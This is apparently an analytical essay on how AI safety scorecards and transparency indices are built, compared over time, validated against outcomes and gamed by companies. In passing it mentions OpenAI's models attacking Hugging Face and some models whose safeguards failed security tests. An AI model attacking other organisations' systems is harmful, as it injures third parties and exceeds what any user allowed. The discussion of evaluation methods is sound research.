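Attributing a change in a company's grade to its conduct requires a documented change in what the company did and some idea of how the grade would have changed anyway. Safety frameworks offer the best case. In December 2024, neither Meta nor xAI had published one, and each scored 0.35 in that domain. A year later both had, and they scored 1.62 and 1.50. But Z.ai's score also rose, from 0.35 to 0.88, though it still had no published framework. If Z.ai's gain of 0.53 came entirely from new criteria and more generous reviewers, publishing a framework raised Meta's score by about 0.7 points and xAI's by about 0.6. The true effect was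 probably larger, because the reviewers also gave Z.ai credit for investing in its safety team.

Anthropic's grade for current harms fell from B- to C+ in December 2025. The institute attributes this partly to Anthropic's decision that August to start training on users' conversations by default. It is unclear how much the decision lowered the grade, because the institute had also replaced two of the tests in that domain.

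Some grade changes reflect openness more than safety. In July 2026, xAI left the survey unanswered for the first time, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta, which had not given substantive answers before, rose from D- to D+ in the same domain.

Other grades rose as the evidence worsened. In July 2025, the reviewers praised Anthropic for being the only company to run a trial with human participants on whether its flagship model could help with bioterrorism. Anthropic's next risk assessment had no such trial, yet its score in that domain rose from 2.50 to 3.18. In July 2026, its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer complained that its weaker pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Improvements elsewhere in Anthropic's work may have outweighed both changes, but the grades alone do not show whether they did.

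DeepSeek's score for risk assessment rose from 0 to 1.00 during 2025, while the institute was still urging the company to publish basic evaluations of its models. One possible reason is that the institute had begun giving reviewers background on Chinese regulation. It had acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and could disadvantage Chinese companies. This change may have made comparisons between countries fairer, but it made DeepSeek's two scores harder to compare.

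Even moving an indicator to another domain can affect the grades. An indicator on lobbying was in the governance domain in July 2025, and a similar one was in information sharing that December. Google DeepMind's grade for governance rose from D to C-, while its grade for information sharing fell from B to C. One would expect this pattern from the move alone, though the company had also shared details of its whistleblowing policy. If indicators are weighted equally within each domain, the move also halved lobbying's share of the overall score, from 1/30 to 1/60, because information sharing has more indicators.

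Only four reviewers served on all four panels. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether these four became stricter or their new colleagues were stricter. The institute could publish the four reviewers' average without revealing individual grades.

Part of the rise in the six companies' average during 2025 was probably real, since several of them published frameworks or disclosed more. The 0.11 drop in 2026 is too small to be good evidence that companies became less careful.

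### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An older index shows more clearly what happens when the criteria change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said later editions would adjust the indicators as AI and AI policy changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and compares it with the first two.

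| Edition | Companies | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but every company submitted its own report |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 55 new indicators, 36 altered and 9 unchanged; 7 companies submitted reports |

The rise in 2024 reflects a real increase in disclosure, though the index itself prompted much of it. In their reports, companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators, and they might not have published it without the index.

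The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but they had also made many indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

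Companies also engaged less with the researchers in 2025. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies had a chance to respond to their initial results, so a company that stops engaging may get a lower score even if its other practices stay the same.

Some comparisons are still valid despite these problems. IBM scored 95 in 2025 and xAI scored 14 under the same criteria, so changes since 2024 do not affect that comparison. Meta's score fell 29 points between the two editions while Amazon's fell only 2, and both companies submitted reports each time. Stricter criteria could have affected Meta more, but such a large difference suggests that Meta disclosed less. Changes in specific disclosures are the best evidence. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model training in 2024 but not in 2025.

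Keeping the criteria fixed gives a cleaner test. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the indicators from 2025 to 41 model releases, looking only at what developers disclosed about the first and largest stage of training. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This supports the conclusion of Wan and colleagues, but only for models whose weights are publicly available. The study also relies on documents available in 2026, so an older model may score higher than it would have at release if its developer added information later.

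Islam and Zaman also found that a total score can stay the same while individual indicators change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of an open-source model, both scored 17 out of 24. OLMo 3 gained credit on three indicators, including the mix of subjects in its training data, and lost it on three others, including the amount of computing power used in the final training run.

### Indicators and trackers that go out of date

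An indicator stops distinguishing between companies once they all satisfy it. For example, all 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's study met the criterion for disclosing the stages of a model's development, so it added one point to every score. The Future of Life Institute has said it prefers indicators that reveal differences between companies. This makes sense for a ranking but can hide progress over time. Suppose a company meets six of ten indicators, including two that every company meets. If the organisers replace those two with harder ones that nobody meets, its score drops from 60% to 40% even though its conduct hasn't changed. The organisers would also no longer notice if a company abandoned one of the practices they had stopped measuring.

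Some trackers stop being updated. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, was last updated on 15 September 2025. His other project, AISafetyClaims.org, had last changed two weeks before that. The institute had used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research as evidence for its existential safety grades, so its staff had to add the newer papers themselves. In December 2025, it had dropped two robustness tests from its index because they were one-off exercises that nobody could repeat on new models. Readers can easily mistake old scores for current ones, so every tracker should display the date of its latest evidence.

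Surveys provide information that companies do not publish, but the set of companies that answer keeps changing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind received the best assessment for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, which it had described in the survey but not published. If the company stopped answering, its grade could fall without any change in the policy.

Candid answers can hurt a company too. In 2026, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Its competitors may have done the same or worse, but they gave reviewers less to criticise. To encourage participation, the first edition lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it didn't engage with the survey. This reduced the overall score by only about 0.05 points, so a company with embarrassing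 answers could still have done better by staying silent.

An index's target date can also turn out to be too late. The questions in Metaculus' AGI Readiness Index are about what will exist around 2030. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI might not meet every definition of AGI, but it could make preparations in 2029 too late. A US incident list that first appeared that year would still count as a success on the index.

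Metaculus could address this by asking the same question for several dates. Suppose forecasters gave the list a 20% chance of existing at the start of 2028 and a 50% chance at the start of 2030. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving on each date, and its timing did not affect the list, the chance of having the list in time would be 35%. Asking whether the list will exist "when AGI arrives" would be simpler, but people would have to agree on when it had arrived.

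### Keeping scores comparable

Index organisers should keep a core set of indicators unchanged for several years and report the score on that set separately. The Future of Life Institute came close to this in July 2026, when it kept all 35 of its previous indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. But it included the new indicators in the grade for current harms, so readers cannot tell how much they changed that grade. A fixed core will gradually miss new risks, so organisers should also publish a second score that includes the latest indicators.

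When criteria change, the organisers should rescore earlier years under the new ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), for example, corrected errors in a test of AI agents on office tasks and ran the same model, GPT-4, on both versions. Its score rose from 49% to 57%. Comparing GPT-4's old score with a newer model's score on the corrected test would therefore overestimate progress.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes in national AI policies by comparing equivalent evidence from this edition and the first, such as whether a government has adopted a policy and whether it is enforceable. It does not compare countries' overall scores between editions, because a difference could come from either the country or the method. When an indicator had changed substantially, the index reclassified the old evidence under the new definition. This is much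 more reliable than comparing totals, but it covers only 14 of the index's 38 indicators.

Rescoring takes a lot of work. The 2025 transparency index alone took its team a year. AI could reduce this work. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for evidence on six companies, it found information that people had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for eight. Experts still had to check its results. Using an agent also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a more thorough search can raise a company's score even if the company has published nothing new.

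If rescoring every year is impractical, the organisers can score one year under both sets of criteria. Suppose a company scores 60 in the first year, and in the second scores 66 under the old criteria and 50 under the new ones. It improved by 6 points on the old scale, but someone who saw only the published totals of 60 and 50 would think it had got worse.

Organisers should also publish the components and show how much the results depend on the weights. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index included numerical scores for each domain, so this dependence is easy to test. The table shows how leaving out each of the six domains in turn affects each company's result.

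| Company | Published score | Range of scores | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.46–2.96 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.17–2.57 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 1.96–2.26 | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.97–1.33 | 4 | 4–5 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.96–1.28 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 0.99–1.25 | 6 | 4–8 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.87–1.22 | 7 | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86–1.17 | 8 | 7–8 |

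The top three stay in the same order whichever single domain is left out. Meta's position is much less certain, since it comes fourth without information sharing and last without safety frameworks. In July 2026, the institute listed Meta's rise from sixth to fourth among its main findings, but a different choice of domains would already have put Meta fourth in December.

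## Testing whether the indicators predict good outcomes

A company's rank could stay the same under every choice of weights and still be unrelated to how much danger the company poses. To show that a high score means lower risk, researchers would need to compare the harm later caused by many developers with different scores, adjusting for how dangerous their models were to begin with. Nobody has such data for AI. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could become substantially safer by copying the best parts of each other's frameworks, but they add that this assumes "Framework quality correlates with risk reduction".

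Weaker tests are possible, such as checking whether independent raters agree, whether scores in a similar field predicted later outcomes, and whether a score is still informative once companies are trying to raise it.

### Agreement between scorecards

Two raters who measure the same thing competently should put companies in roughly the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this on a scale from -1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the same order):

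ρ = 1 - 6 × Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks.

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) put Anthropic first with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind (21%), OpenAI (17%), Meta (5%), xAI (3%) and DeepSeek (1%). That month's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute ranked these six in the same order, except that it put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI ahead of Meta. Four companies therefore differ by one rank, the squared differences sum to 4, and the Spearman rank correlation is 1 - 24/210, or 0.89. Two raters who ordered six companies at random would agree at least this closely less than 2% of the time.

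The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of scorecards, with a small correction for ties.

| Scorecards | Companies on both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (July 2025) and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.89 |
| Stelling and colleagues (frameworks) and Wang and colleagues (White House promises) | 8 | 0.86 |
| Future of Life Institute (December 2025) and Wan and colleagues (transparency) | 7 | 0.71 |
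| Future of Life Institute (December 2025) and Stelling and colleagues (frameworks) | 5 | 0.70 |
| Stelling and colleagues (frameworks) and Wan and colleagues (transparency) | 6 | 0.54 |
| Wan and colleagues (transparency) and Wang and colleagues (White House promises) | 6 | -0.26 |

These figures are rough because they cover so few companies. Two random rankings of five companies would have a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time. Much of the agreement is also about which companies lead. In the third row, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places on both scorecards, but the correlation among the other four companies is -0.40, mainly because xAI ranks first of the four on one scorecard and last on the other.

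The negative correlation in the last row is surprising because the two studies share some researchers and much of their method. Of the six companies, IBM ranks first for transparency and last for keeping its White House commitments, while OpenAI ranks fifth for transparency and first for keeping its commitments. This is probably because the transparency index has many questions about training data and computing power, which the commitments did not cover. A company can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other without either study being wrong.

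High agreement would be stronger evidence if the raters worked independently. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, and uses AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. All the raters also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a misleading safety report could skew every rating in the same direction and increase agreement.

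### What investors' ratings suggest

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to judge how responsibly companies behave, have had the same problem on a much larger scale. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies' scores for 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average in another's ratings.

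Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to accounting standards that have converged over a century, and partly to the clear definition of creditworthiness as the probability that a borrower will default. Neither ESG performance nor readiness for transformative AI has such a definition.

They also worked out why the agencies disagreed. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency turned its category scores into a rating, and divided the disagreement into three parts:

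| Source | What differs | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How raters assess the same attribute | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | Which attributes they include | Only one includes lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | How much each attribute counts | One gives labour practices more weight than lobbying | 6% |

Nobody has done this for AI scorecards, but examples of each kind of disagreement are easy to find. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta largely because only AI Lab Watch counts safety research, which is a difference in scope. METR and SaferAI disagree about whether xAI has a condition for halting development, which is a difference in measurement. If the proportions are similar for AI, arguing over weights will achieve little, and raters would do better to publish the evidence behind each score, as SaferAI does.

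Raters' general impressions of a company caused some of the measurement problem. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others, and this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. This could also happen on the AI Safety Index, where a reviewer may grade one company in several domains. Anthropic led five of the six domains in July 2026. That could be because it did better in those domains or because reviewers had a good general impression of it, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing each reviewer's grades.

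Ratings can still be useful when they disagree this much. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found a signal in noisy ESG scores, especially about stock returns. However, epidemiologists found in 2020 that ratings can agree and still be wrong.

### The index that met its pandemic

The Global Health Security Index is the closest precedent for testing a readiness index against a real disaster. It came out in October 2019, a few months before Covid-19 spread around the world, and scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, as well as on their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to biological threats. The United States ranked first but went on to report more Covid-19 deaths than any other country.

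Early tests found that the Global Health Security index predicted outcomes poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared it with the Joint External Evaluation, another measure of countries' preparedness. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths per million people. Both correlations with deaths were positive, so countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published attempts to assess the index by then had found that it failed.

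How well the index predicted death rates depended heavily on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was 0.52, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was -0.55, so the countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

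Differences in how countries counted deaths also distorted the early results. Suppose a well-prepared country has 100 Covid deaths per 100,000 people and records 90% of them, while a poorly prepared one has 150 and records 40%. The official figures are 90 and 60, so the country that did better looks worse. Incident lists have the same problem, since a developer that looks hard for failures will find more of them. Age also distorted the Covid comparison, because the disease was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries tend to have a larger share of them.

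*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both distortions and held countries' income constant. The table shows how the death rate 300 days after a country's first reported case changed with each 10% increase in the country's score.

| Deaths counted | Change in death rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
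| Adjusted for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Adjusted for missing data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The fully adjusted result was in the hoped-for direction, but at best only just statistically significant. The relationship was stronger at 100 days, when the rate was 16% lower. The index seems to have contained some information about how countries would cope, but much less than a precise ranking of 195 countries implies.

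A simple correlation can show that an index failed to predict reported deaths, but not whether the index or the death figures were wrong. Goldschmidt compares fairly similar countries, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. Adjustments remove known distortions, but researchers choose them after the event, and someone who wanted an index to look predictive could keep trying adjustments until one gave that result. Adjustments for age and missing data are easier to defend than most, because there were good reasons to expect both to matter. None of these studies can prove that preparedness itself saved lives, since countries that prepare well may also differ in other ways, such as how much people trust their government.

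The evidence also took years to arrive. In July 2026, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) was still examining how preparedness related to deaths in 59 countries.

### Why AI is harder to test

Countries all faced roughly the same virus at roughly the same time, and each country's deaths occurred within its borders. AI developers have different models, and the harm from one company's model may fall on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Developers are also far fewer than countries. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so a relationship as strong as the one Goldschmidt found in July 2021 could easily go undetected.

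The Hugging Face attack was still a small test of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 edition, which used evidence from before the attack, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly for its work with external testers. The attack is awkward for the index, but it does not show that OpenAI is less careful than Mistral, which came last overall, because Mistral may have had no model capable of such an attack. The companies with the best scores tend to have the most dangerous models, just as rich countries had more old people to protect.

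Smaller, more frequent tests would help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July 2026 tests of four models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, while Google's and xAI's did not. These results fit the top of the institute's ranking but fit the middle less well, since Google DeepMind ranked third and xAI seventh. A few years of such results would show whether grades predict how well safeguards work, though not whether those safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

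### When the score becomes the target

An indicator that predicts well today may stop doing so once people have a reason to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. If a school is judged by its exam results, for example, teachers may spend more time on exam technique and less on the subject, so results rise while pupils learn no more.

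Companies can game the grades for published frameworks because graders give credit for text. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputations. They also describe how far a company's practice can differ from its framework. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber capabilities. The final version, published that August, omitted them.

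If companies get credit just for having an auditor, they could choose one with too little expertise or independence to find much. The Future of Life Institute has started asking companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators. This should make a lack of independence harder to hide, though companies can decline to answer.

Grading companies on the incidents they report can distort the count in either direction. If graders penalise companies for each reported incident, companies will report fewer or describe them as something else. If graders reward reporting instead, companies can submit dozens of trivial faults and keep quiet about a serious one.

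Adherence scores can rise because companies make weaker promises, but companies don't always do this to game the scores. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

One defence against gaming is to change the indicators often, before companies learn how to satisfy them with little effort. Similarly, Berg and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. But comparisons over time require a fixed core of indicators. An index could compromise by keeping its topics fixed and varying the checks within each, much as exam boards keep the syllabus and change the questions.

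### What a gamed minimum can still do

The best reply to Goodhart's law is that some requirements remain useful even after companies have learned to game them. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a check passes 95% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. A company that passes then has a 76% chance of being careful. If the careless companies learn what the graders want and 80% of them pass, passing raises the chance that a company is careful only from 50% to 54%. But a company that fails still has an 80% chance of being careless.

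It makes sense to treat a published framework as a minimum, because having one is weak evidence that a company is safe, while lacking one after promising it in Seoul is fairly strong evidence of a problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the same argument for a minimum standard for safeguards, which would identify models that lack defences their competitors already use but would not certify that a model is secure.

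Publishing a ranking may also discourage the worst conduct without encouraging the best. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, clustered in the middle of the researchers' transparency index. They suggest that major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

A minimum has to rise over time, however, because the conduct that was adequate for last year's models may be dangerous with this year's.

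### Readiness relative to danger

A company's readiness can fall even as every indicator rises. If its safeguards improve by half while the danger they must contain doubles, its readiness falls by a quarter (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). Nobody can do this calculation for a real company, because safeguards and danger have no common unit, but real scores have the same problem. The top score on the AI Safety Index was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Unless the reviewers had allowed for this by grading more strictly without saying so, the nearly unchanged score meant less protection relative to the danger.

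The most developed solution is to tie each safeguard to a level of capability, as the thresholds in safety frameworks are meant to do. Stelling and colleagues recommend setting measurable thresholds in pairs. If a model reaches a set level on a risk indicator, the company's protections must reach a matching level on a control indicator, and the company should be able to explain why that level is enough. If the company can't reach it, it should pause.

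Comparing each danger threshold that a company's models have crossed with its matching safeguard would make a better indicator than counting safeguards. Suppose the models have crossed one threshold, and the company has the matching safeguard. A year later, the models have crossed three thresholds, and the company has two of the matching safeguards. The number of safeguards has doubled, but the share of crossed thresholds with a matching safeguard has fallen from 100% to 67%.

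This depends on the least developed part of the frameworks, risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting these thresholds. The median score for that part was 17%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would still get only 39%. A company can also set a threshold so high that its models never cross it, which would keep its score on this indicator at 100%. For the indicator to be trustworthy, someone other than the developer would have to set the thresholds or at least test whether models had crossed them.

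Even a well-chosen pair goes out of date, because better tools or new attack methods can raise the required level of control without any change to the model.

### Partial evidence or false comfort?

People who build scorecards tend to be modest about the numbers. Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, describes its scores and weights as largely judgement calls and endorses the words more than the numbers, but still calls the numbers "much better than nothing" in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. Governments, customers and potential employees have to decide now which companies to trust, and without a scorecard they would probably rely on reputation and advertising. An indicator can also be useful without predicting anything. If it shows that a company has no whistleblowing policy, the company can write one, whether or not anyone has proved that such policies prevent disasters.

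Critics can reply that a number looks more certain than the judgements behind it. One commenter on the scorecard asked what a score of 37% would mean, which is hard to answer when nobody knows what score would be safe. A grade may also draw attention to what is easy to document. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

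A high ranking can give false comfort, as it did early in the pandemic. On 26 February 2020, President Trump held up the Global Health Security Index's ranking at a White House press conference and told reporters that the United States was rated number one. The index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared, but a first-place ranking is easier to quote. AI scorecards could make such misreadings less likely by printing each company's weakest result next to its rank. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic would have appeared as first of nine companies, with a D+ for existential safety.
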